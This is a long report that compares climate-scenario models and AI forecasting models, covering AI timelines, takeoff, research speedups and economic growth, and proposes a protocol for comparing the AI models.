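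In 2019, Joeri Rogelj and colleagues proposed scenarios in which the modeler sets the maximum warming, when it occurs, and how fast temperature falls afterward, if at all. Overshoot then becomes an explicit choice instead of a side effect of the target date. Johansson and colleagues object that a model constrained in this way no longer finds the cheapest path to a given temperature. That matters when estimating costs, but much less when the aim is to identify assumptions hidden in the usual setup.

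#### Nine models without overshoot

Riahi, Bertram and colleagues (2021), in *Cost and attainability of meeting stringent climate targets without overshoot*, applied this design in ENGAGE, a comparison with nine modeling teams. Each team ran two kinds of scenario. In one, total emissions had to be within the carbon budget by 2100, so a model could exceed the budget and remove the excess later. In the other, total emissions up to net zero had to stay within the budget, which ruled out exceeding it and removing the excess later.

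With a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, temperatures peaked up to 0.15°C higher in the scenarios that relied on net-negative emissions. Avoiding the overshoot required more investment at the start, but the teams found long-term economic gains.

In a policy brief on the project, IIASA, an Austrian research institute that hosts one of the teams, reports that the models still included 5 to 10 billion tonnes of carbon removal a year at net zero. Some relied on new forests, others on biomass plants. Riahi and colleagues explain that removal speeds up near-term reductions and offsets emissions that are hard to eliminate, such as those from cement.

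This agreement is stronger evidence than the earlier one because it held when the target changed. The evidence is still limited, since the developers of all nine models had included removal as an option.

#### Much lower energy demand

Grubler, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 degrees C target*, left out carbon capture and also dropped another assumption that most scenarios share, that energy use keeps rising. In their scenario, the energy that consumers and businesses use falls to 245 exajoules in 2050, compared with 274 exajoules in the lowest scenario in the Fifth Assessment Report. That is about 40 percent below its level when the paper was published.

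Living standards do not fall in the scenario. Homes grow to about 30 square meters per person worldwide, and travel in poorer countries more than doubles. But the energy system is smaller because buildings need much less heating and cooling, people share electric vehicles, and one smartphone replaces many separate devices. Solar and wind power can therefore take over quickly enough to meet the 1.5°C target without biomass plants that store carbon.

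The scenario still includes some removal, because growing forests absorb 168 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2100. It also replaces an uncertain assumption about removal with one about energy demand. When energy services became cheaper in the past, people usually bought more of them, and Grubler and colleagues acknowledge that policy would have to prevent this. They found that investment in energy supply would be two to three times lower than in other 1.5°C scenarios, but they had no comparable figures for the cost of the new buildings, vehicles and appliances.

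The low-demand scenario shows that, as of 2018, limiting warming to 1.5°C did not physically require biomass energy with carbon capture and storage. A comparison of models that all projected rising demand could not have shown this. Because the scenario excluded carbon capture by design, it cannot show that a low-demand world would be better off without carbon capture.

### Limits on land and storage

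Later work examined whether the amounts of carbon removal in the scenarios are possible. In *Sustainability limits needed for CO2 removal* (2024), Alexandra Deprez and colleagues argued that the IPCC's upper estimates of feasible removal gave too little weight to food and biodiversity. Biomass and new forests on that scale could require up to 29 million square kilometers of land, about three times the area of the United States.

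In *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (2025), Matthew Gidden and colleagues excluded areas where storage would be risky, such as those prone to earthquakes. They estimated that about 1,460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide could be stored safely underground, with a range of 1,290 to 2,710 billion. Using all of this capacity for carbon removal would lower global temperature by about 0.7°C.

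GET-Climate allows for 2,000 billion tonnes of storage, above the central estimate but within the range. Its 1.6°C scenarios would also fit under the central estimate, since they store about 1,000 billion tonnes from biomass by 2100. But that would leave less than 500 billion tonnes for all later generations and for any carbon dioxide captured from fossil fuel plants and factories. A model that stops in 2100 does not account for the value of the remaining space.

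The newest climate scenarios, described by van Vuuren and Ziehn, were designed for CMIP7 and the IPCC's seventh assessment. They include a "very low" scenario with fast early cuts and a "low to negative" one with slower cuts and more removal later. Climate modelers can compare the two to see how a larger overshoot affects the planet, including changes that cooling may not reverse. Even the lowest scenario exceeds 1.5°C, so some overshoot of that target is now a consequence of past emissions, much as van Vuuren, Hof and colleagues had warned.

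### How to look for shared assumptions

An organizer can begin with a table of every model's assumptions and look for rows in which all the entries are the same. This one is invented but typical of the 2010s:

| Assumption | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the target applies | 2100 | 2100 | 2100 |
| Discount rate | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Main removal method | Biomass with storage | Biomass with storage | Biomass with storage |
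| Energy demand | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Biomass available per year (exajoules) | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The spread among these models would reflect some of the uncertainty about the supply of biomass and almost none of the uncertainty about the other four rows. Some shared assumptions are justified, such as the assumption in all climate models that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. The organizer needs to pick the shared assumptions that lack good evidence, change each in at least one model and see how much the results move. It is safer to change some of them together as well, because they can interact.

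The table lists only the assumptions that someone thought to write down, and modelers who have always set targets for 2100 may not regard that date as an assumption. This is the best reason for the public review of protocols that Fujimori and colleagues propose. An ecologist would probably ask where the biomass would grow, and a geologist where the carbon dioxide would be stored. Some of Fuss's coauthors on the 2014 warning were carbon-cycle scientists, but by then the scenarios were already in the IPCC's report, and the same questions would have been easier to answer before anyone ran a model.

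The organizer should also require a run without the option that most models rely on. If the models still reach the target, the difference in cost and timing shows how much the option contributes. If a model has no solution, the team should report that. Four of the 168 combinations that Emmerling and colleagues tried had no solution, and the simpler of Johansson and colleagues' two models could not meet the strictest ceiling they had planned. When teams submit only successful runs, the database overrepresents models that reach the target easily.

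A run may fail even if the target is possible, for example because the developers capped how fast other technologies can grow. Such caps were too low for solar power. The organizer should ask which limit caused the failure and try relaxing it.

Some assumptions are too deeply built into a model for its team to switch off. A model that minimizes cost over a century with perfect foresight cannot easily represent governments that plan ten years ahead and break their promises. The organizer needs other kinds of models for this, such as simulations in which people decide step by step without knowing the future. If these also produce large-scale carbon removal, the result does not depend on least-cost planning.

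A different kind of model provides an independent check only if its inputs are different too. Fuss and colleagues mention a comparison of ten Earth system models, which calculate the planet's physics and chemistry and contain no economics or discounting. Two thirds of them required net-negative emissions after 2050. But these models calculated which emissions would produce a given path of carbon dioxide in the air, and the low path came from an integrated assessment model that had already used removal, so the result is not independent support for removal.

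## The AI forecasting models there are to compare

Several groups have built models to forecast when AI will gain certain abilities, how fast it will improve after that, and what it will do to the economy. Each group has run its own model on its own assumptions. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have organized an intercomparison of these models.

### Timelines and takeoff

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that matches humans. The model, known as *biological anchors*, compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation used in the largest training run. Cotra estimated the computation needed by comparison with the human brain, and it falls as algorithms improve. The largest training run grows as chips get cheaper and developers spend more. Human-level AI becomes possible when the two amounts meet. Cotra's median estimate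 was 2050.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model also covers *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from one specified level of capability to a much higher one. Davidson measured it from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Cotra had assumed that algorithms and chips improve at steady rates. In Davidson's model, they improve faster when companies spend more on research, and AI does part of that research before it can do all of it. The model predicted full automation in 2040, and Davidson gave even odds that takeoff would last less than three years.

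Both models assumed far too low a rate of algorithmic progress. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200 percent. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements. Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper about one task. With newer data, Davidson's model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so its inputs, rather than its equations, account for much of the original delay.

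The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its forecasts on test results instead of the brain. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures each system's *time horizon*, the length of coding task it can complete half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. The group extrapolates the trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their medians were somewhat later. The timelines model behind the scenario predicted full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028.

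In December 2025 the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which works in three stages:

1. **Coding.** The modeler guesses which time horizon would let a company replace its whole coding staff. The model calculates when AI will reach it, allowing for slower growth in computing power and for AI's own contribution to research. The group calls this milestone the *automated coder*.
2. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes all human researchers at the company unnecessary.
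3. **Self-improvement.** Progress speeds up if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise it slows until more computing power arrives.

The program runs many simulations with different parameter values and produces a probability distribution of dates. Only some of the values come from data, and the rest are the modelers' guesses.

### What a new model did to the forecast

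The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old model's. With median parameters, the old model gave 2027 or 2028 and the new one gave 2032. The developers attributed most of the shift to a less optimistic account of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. They also reported that the modeling changes had affected their views more than the new data had.

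When the model came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Changing the model moved the forecast by more than the gap between these two colleagues, who were using the same model. Anyone who had seen only the first model's probability distribution would have missed the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model.

The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. By April, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New measurements had shown time horizons growing faster. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new AI system had impressed him.

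By August the group had doubts about relying on time horizons, since nobody knows which length corresponds to replacing a coding staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the milestone. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses *uplift*, how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In a simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

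months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The other two rows change one number each:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Months remaining | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |

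Both alternatives have some support. Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, although employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date. Kokotajlo found it striking that they did so "independently", but one person had chosen the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. Lifland did see the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

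The same update gives dates for the automated coder from three people who started from the same model, chose their own parameters and then adjusted the results by judgment:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

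These differences resemble the team effect among wheat modelers who used the same program. They probably understate the effect, because the three work together and Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland on the doubling time. The medians differ by about two years, while the dates in the last column differ by 40.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large below 4 percent. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That is a later stage than automated coding, so the delay introduced in December 2025 has essentially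 disappeared.

The group has not determined why its model was wrong. Most of the quick extrapolations it used in the meantime put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Running the existing model but keeping only simulations with the 1.7-fold speedup gives February 2027. These methods use the METR estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either could shift several of them together.

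Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They model this as another milestone that faster AI research will reach. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI research is accelerating but argues that progress in other fields may depend on collecting data in those fields, and that the METR report provides no evidence about this. Changing the model's parameters cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about the model's structure.

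Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions the data instead. At an 80 percent success rate, METR's tests implied time horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a test, so both sets of numbers can be right. But a model that uses test results to predict when a company can replace its staff works only if the two sets are closely related.

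### Technology and economy in one model

The research group Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), a model that links AI development to the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase *effective compute*, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks people do. Automation raises output, and part of that output is invested in more AI. Limits on how fast anyone can build factories and data centers slow this cycle.

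*GATE* calculates the investment plan that is best for consumers over time. Like the climate policy models that relied on carbon removal, its basic version assumes a planner who knows the future. This planner invests heavily in AI before the returns arrive, when real investors might hesitate. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which should moderate investment. The model leaves out shortages of training data and any productivity growth that doesn't come from AI.

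In the default run, the economy grows by about 30 percent a year. One of the model's authors has said that this was not a personal forecast.

### Economic impact

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work, which requires no simulation. If AI affects 5 percent of the work and saves 14 percent of its cost, productivity rises by 0.7 percent in total, or about 0.07 percent a year over a decade. If AI affects 20 percent of the work and saves 30 percent of its cost, productivity rises by 6 percent, or about 0.6 percent a year.

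Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that Acemoglu estimated AI would raise annual productivity growth by about 0.07 percentage points. His estimate was this low because most tasks exposed to AI seemed either to have little value or to be beyond what AI could do reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 0.5 to 1.3 points, at least seven times as much. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, both papers use the same formula, so the whole difference comes from the inputs.

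*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, compares two extreme cases. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", it can replace workers and researchers, and companies can make more copies of it as long as they have the computing power. A growth model simulates both from 2025 to 2045 with many different parameter values. Annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World on average, and the median difference is 2.6 points. The most important inputs are how many AI agents a given amount of computing power supports and how much the economy invests in computing.

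The average is above the median because growth explodes in some runs. Those runs also affect the headline figure for Agent World's output in 2045, which the report variously gives as three, 3.6 and nearly four times that of Tool World. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World only about twice as large. The model's assumptions mostly determine which world grows faster, as Sytsma acknowledges, because the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition. The size of the gap is more informative, but it depends on parameters that nobody has measured in such an economy.

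*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a model published by Anthropic's research institute. The user specifies how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms adopt it, how much it improves each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The model calculates output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Tasks that people still perform limit the gains from the others, because a large increase in one kind of work is worth less if other kinds do not keep up. Displaced office workers also need time to find jobs in other occupations.

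In the paper's three examples, output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme case, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher than without AI.

This model and *GATE* differ in ways that could explain much of the gap in their projected growth. Korinek and colleagues' model stops at 2030, leaves out advances in robots, and omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce runaway growth. Korinek also coauthored a 2026 paper with Davidson and others in which, under different assumptions, automated research does produce runaway growth.

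### The results side by side

| Published | Model or source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Human-level AI | 2050 |
| 2023 | Davidson | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | 2040 |
| March 2025 | *GATE*, median parameters | Human-level AI | 2034 |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 timelines model | Full automation of coding | 2027–2028 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Full automation of coding | 2032 |
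| August 2026 | AI Futures Model, three forecasters | Automated coder | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

| Published | Source | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Acemoglu | Added productivity growth | 0.07 points a year |
| 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | Added productivity growth | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year |
| 2025 | *GATE*, default run | Total growth | About 30% a year |
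| 2025 | Sytsma | Growth in Agent World minus growth in Tool World, 2025–2045 | 3.8 points a year |
| 2026 | Korinek and colleagues | Output in 2030 compared with no AI | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher |

The models in these tables are used to answer different questions, so the spread in their results doesn't measure how much they disagree. Even a single result can be reported as several different numbers. The extreme case by Korinek and colleagues raises output by 32 percent, which averages about 7 percentage points of extra growth a year over four years. But most of the effect comes late, and growth in 2030 is 15 percent. Sytsma cites Acemoglu's estimate as 0.10 to 0.16 points a year, while Karger and colleagues cite it as 0.07. The lower figure is for *total factor productivity*, which leaves out growth from additional investment.

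The choice of milestones causes the same problem. With the same model, Davidson gave a 50 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years when its start and end were defined by tasks in the whole economy, but about 30 percent when they were defined by the automation of AI research.

Not all of these results are forecasts. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and Sytsma warns against reading the two worlds as predictions. The AI Futures Project does make forecasts, but since August 2026 its forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point, so some of the changes between forecasts may reflect a change in the question.

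### The nearest existing exercises

In October 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting platform Metaculus hosted the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston for 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters. Everyone considered the same three scenarios for 2030: better versions of existing systems, AI that beats people at most well-defined tasks, and AI that beats them at all cognitive work.

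Five groups drew diagrams of how AI would affect the economy, with arrows from measurable quantities, such as the length of clinical trials, to outcomes such as productivity or inequality. Each group chose a different outcome, so nobody could compare their results. Participants based their Metaculus forecasts on their own expectations about AI rather than the shared scenarios, so those forecasts did not provide a comparison either.

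The Forecasting Research Institute came closer with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the institute's summary of the study by Karger and colleagues, reports that 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public answered identical questions about the US economy. They first gave their own expectations, then made forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI.

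The median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent a year. Under the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. AI in this scenario is more capable than in the extreme case by Korinek and colleagues, yet growth is less than a quarter as fast. The two are not strictly comparable, because the survey's scenario specifies only what AI can do, and respondents judge for themselves how widely people use it.

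Karger and colleagues also split the experts' disagreement by source, much as climate scientists do. Most of the long-run disagreement came from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less came from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. If that is also true of the models, giving them all the same path of AI progress would leave much of the disagreement in place.

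The survey, however, compares people's judgments. Respondents explained their answers in writing, but an organizer cannot change one of an economist's assumptions and rerun the forecast. Most of the published models do not test those judgments either. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. To check that against *GATE*, someone would have to add Moll and Imas's reasons for delay to its equations.

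### What the teams share

The teams are less separate than their results suggest:

| Shared element | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Cotra's method of estimating the computation needed | Davidson's model, *GATE* |
| Research in which new ideas get harder to find | Davidson's model, *GATE*, the AI Futures Model, Sytsma, Korinek and colleagues |
| METR's measurements | AI 2027, the AI Futures Model |
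| Anthropic | Supplied survey and revenue data that the AI Futures Project uses; its institute published the model by Korinek and colleagues |
| Funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker | Davidson's report, the RAND program behind Sytsma, the survey by Karger and colleagues |

The modelers also have personal links to one another. Epoch AI built the web version of Davidson's model before it published *GATE*. The November update by Lifland and colleagues uses a small model of Davidson's as one of its methods. Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, who co-wrote the survey, have also written with Korinek about AI and growth. The paper by Korinek and colleagues builds on Acemoglu's earlier work on automation, and Acemoglu commented on a draft.

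A shared funder is the weakest reason to expect these models to make the same errors. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings, and the studies that Open Philanthropy helped pay for reached very different conclusions about growth. Shared equations and data are stronger reasons. In 1995, Charles Jones, one of Korinek's coauthors, developed the standard version of the equation for research. If that equation overstates how quickly ideas become harder to find once AI does the research, several of these models will be too cautious for the same reason.

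Several models also leave out the same events. Sytsma assumes that developers solve the safety problems of advanced AI and that policy does not restrict its use. Korinek and colleagues omit catastrophic risks and politics, and the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Comparing the models' published results would not show how much a major accident or a government-imposed pause would change those results.

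## Designing an intercomparison for AI timelines, takeoff and economic impact

The protocol below is a proposal that no organization has adopted. Each team would do a run with its own assumptions, four runs on shared scenarios, some diagnostic runs and two tests on past data. Most of the rules are based on problems in earlier comparisons.

### Proposed scenarios

Each team begins with its *own best case*, a run with the inputs it considers most likely. It submits this run before it sees the organizer's numbers. The team then runs four scenarios, which combine two uncertainties at two levels:

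| | AI speeds up research 1.2-fold on January 1, 2027 | AI speeds up research 2.6-fold on January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows 1.5-fold a year | Slow, weak | Slow, strong |
| Computing power grows 4-fold a year | Fast, weak | Fast, strong |

The growth rates apply to the computing power used in the largest training runs from 2027 through 2030. After that, growth is 1.5-fold a year in all scenarios. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts past growth at about 4-fold a year, with better chips contributing about 1.5-fold and higher spending 2.5-fold. The slow level therefore represents a case where chips keep improving but spending stops rising. Over four years, computing power would grow 256-fold at the fast level and 5-fold at the slow one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts recent growth at about 5-fold a year, so the fast level is not extreme.

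The levels for AI's effect on research come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues converted the central estimate into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. The same calculation for the ends of the range gives the two levels, about 1.2 and 2.6. They need to be far apart because the calculation relies on METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed. The weaker level is also close to the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that one well-informed forecaster had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

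The speedup refers to the overall pace of AI progress, not employee productivity. Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Each team adjusts its model to match the prescribed speedup on January 1, 2027, and lists the parameters it changed. The model then calculates how the speedup grows, which the protocol leaves open because it is one of the teams' main disagreements.

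More uncertainties would make the exercise unmanageable. CFG, a European think tank, built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions. The answers can be combined in 512 ways, and CFG used judgment to reduce these to about ten. Using judgment works for written scenarios, but a modeling team would have to run every combination to separate the effects.

All these runs assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Because the AI Futures Project makes the same assumption, the protocol adds an optional run in which no developer trains a larger model in 2028 or 2029.

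### Outputs

Each team that forecasts dates reports them for three milestones:

- **Automated coder:** The leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Tenfold research:** AI makes overall AI progress ten times as fast as it would be without AI.
- **Top-expert AI:** AI does virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as the best human experts.

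CFG set its threshold for automated research at a threefold speedup, which is now too low to be useful because the upper end of METR's range already reaches it. An advantage of the tenfold milestone is that many models can calculate it directly, whereas a milestone based on layoffs requires modelers to guess what would persuade a company to lay off its engineers.

For each milestone, the team gives the dates by which it sees a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arrival, and the probability that the milestone arrives after 2100 or never. Reporting only medians would hide much of the disagreement, since the August forecasts from the AI Futures Model differed far more in their 90 percent dates than in their medians.

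Takeoff is the time from the automated coder to top-expert AI. The team has to calculate it within each simulation and then find the percentiles, because subtracting one median date from another can give the wrong answer:

| | Automated coder | Top-expert AI | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation 1 | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years |
| Simulation 2 | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Simulation 3 | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
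| Median | 2030 | 2033 | 1 year |

The median dates are three years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year. Teams should also report the 90th percentile of takeoff length. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model's forecasts for the takeoff period the paper studies have medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

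The economic outputs are inflation-adjusted GDP growth and the *labor share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, in 2030, 2035 and 2040. The list includes 2030 because the model by Korinek and colleagues stops there. Teams report growth during each of those calendar years, since the same simulation can otherwise produce several headline numbers. They also state whether their figures are for the United States or the world. *GATE*, for example, simulates the world economy. It can assume that all displaced workers move to other tasks or that they leave the labor force for good, so its operators should report the labor share under both assumptions.

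Few models produce all these outputs. The AI Futures Model gives dates but no GDP, while the model by Korinek and colleagues gives GDP but no dates. A team writes "not modeled" for any output its model doesn't produce. If the team filled the gap with its own judgment, readers would mistake an opinion for a model result.

Some economic models need AI progress as an input. Their teams wait for the other submissions, then run their models twice, once with the earliest submitted median dates and once with the latest. The difference between the two results shows how much they depend on when AI arrives. Teams could also combine parts of different models. For example, Epoch AI designed *GATE*'s AI development module so that other economic models can use it.

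### Common inputs and how uncertain they are

For the shared scenarios, all teams use the same versions of the same data, frozen on the day the final protocol comes out. Revised data can change forecasts even when nothing has changed in the world. In April, a new version of METR's measurements was one reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier.

The proposed series for time horizons comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. The doubling time is the more reliable number. METR's earlier analysis treated the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) dropped that assumption and found that the doubling time changed by less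 than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

The meaning of a doubling is less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with length, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A team that fits a steady trend through the shorter tasks may mistake this easy stretch for fast progress.

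Naam objects that tests overstate what AI can do in real work. At an 80 percent success rate, one extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its own work. That would put OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or roughly two years at 3.6 months each. The protocol includes an optional run that starts from the lower number. A team doing this run should also estimate how long a real task, measured the same way, an AI would need to handle to replace a coding staff, because that requirement may be lower too.

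The second common input is *algorithmic efficiency*, how many times less computation developers need each year to reach the same performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. The older estimates in the table are from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), with halving times converted to yearly gains:

| What the researchers measured | Gain per year | Range |
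|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Price of answering science questions, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |

Over four years, a gain of 2.7-fold a year compounds to about 50-fold, and 6-fold a year to about 1,300-fold. The range around the 6-fold estimate is wide mainly because the estimate depends on how much a model improves from extra computation alone, and Ho and colleagues had enough data to measure this for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Those families implied gains of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year.

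Modelers can therefore defend very different numbers. *From AGI to ASI* cites the sixfold estimate but cautiously uses threefold. Multiplying that by the growth in computing power gives about 11-fold growth in effective compute a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. Sixfold would have given about 22. Under the protocol, teams use sixfold in the main runs and repeat one scenario with threefold and twelvefold.

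The higher value is there because of a problem with the third input, training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Such an error also affects estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose effective compute grew 24-fold a year, and researchers attribute 4-fold to more computation and 6-fold to better algorithms. If computation actually grew only 2-fold, algorithms must have contributed 12-fold. Both splits fit the past equally well, but if computing power stops growing, projected growth is 6-fold a year under the first and 12-fold under the second. Anyone who corrects the compute series should therefore re-estimate algorithmic progress too. However, if the compute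 estimates were too high by the same factor every year, neither growth rate would change, so the coordinators should ask Anthropic when the overestimates began.

A single yearly rate may also be too simple. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the same period of innovation made training about 8 times as efficient for small models but more than 3,000 times as efficient for large ones. A team can make efficiency gains depend on scale in its own best case.

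### Diagnostic runs

The diagnostic runs show which parts of a model produce its forecast. Each team repeats the "fast, strong" scenario in three ways:

- with computing power fixed at its January 2027 level
- with AI's effect on research turned off
- with both changes at once

If top-expert AI arrives almost as soon when computing power is held fixed, the forecast depends mainly on AI improving its own algorithms. The combined run shows whether the two changes interact. A team whose model never reaches the milestone reports that too.

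Next, pairs of teams exchange parameters. This invented example shows median dates for top-expert AI:

| | Parameters from Team A | Parameters from Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's model | 2029 | 2033 |
| Team B's model | 2030 | 2036 |

The two teams' forecasts are seven years apart. Switching to the other team's parameters moves the forecast date by four years in Team A's model and six in Team B's, or five on average. Switching models moves it by one or three years, depending on whose parameters are used, or two on average. Most of the disagreement is therefore about parameter values, and more data might resolve that part.

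Some parameters have no counterpart in the other model. Davidson's model, for example, has no required time horizon. Teams should start with the parameters for how much research AI can take over, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that these are highly uncertain and dominate the output of Davidson's model.

At least two teams run each open model. Anyone can change the parameters of the AI Futures Model and *GATE* on their websites, so this requires no new software. The coordinators randomly assign models to the additional teams and give those teams the documentation but not the developers' preferred parameter values.

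### Hindcasts

In the hindcasts, each team runs its model with data frozen at the end of 2022 and again at the end of August 2024. The coordinators compare the results with later benchmark scores, training compute and AI company revenue.

The 2024 date falls just before the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Ho and colleagues tried a simple extrapolation from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They describe this starting date as close to the most pessimistic possible. It is a good test because epidemic models also did worst when the trend changed.

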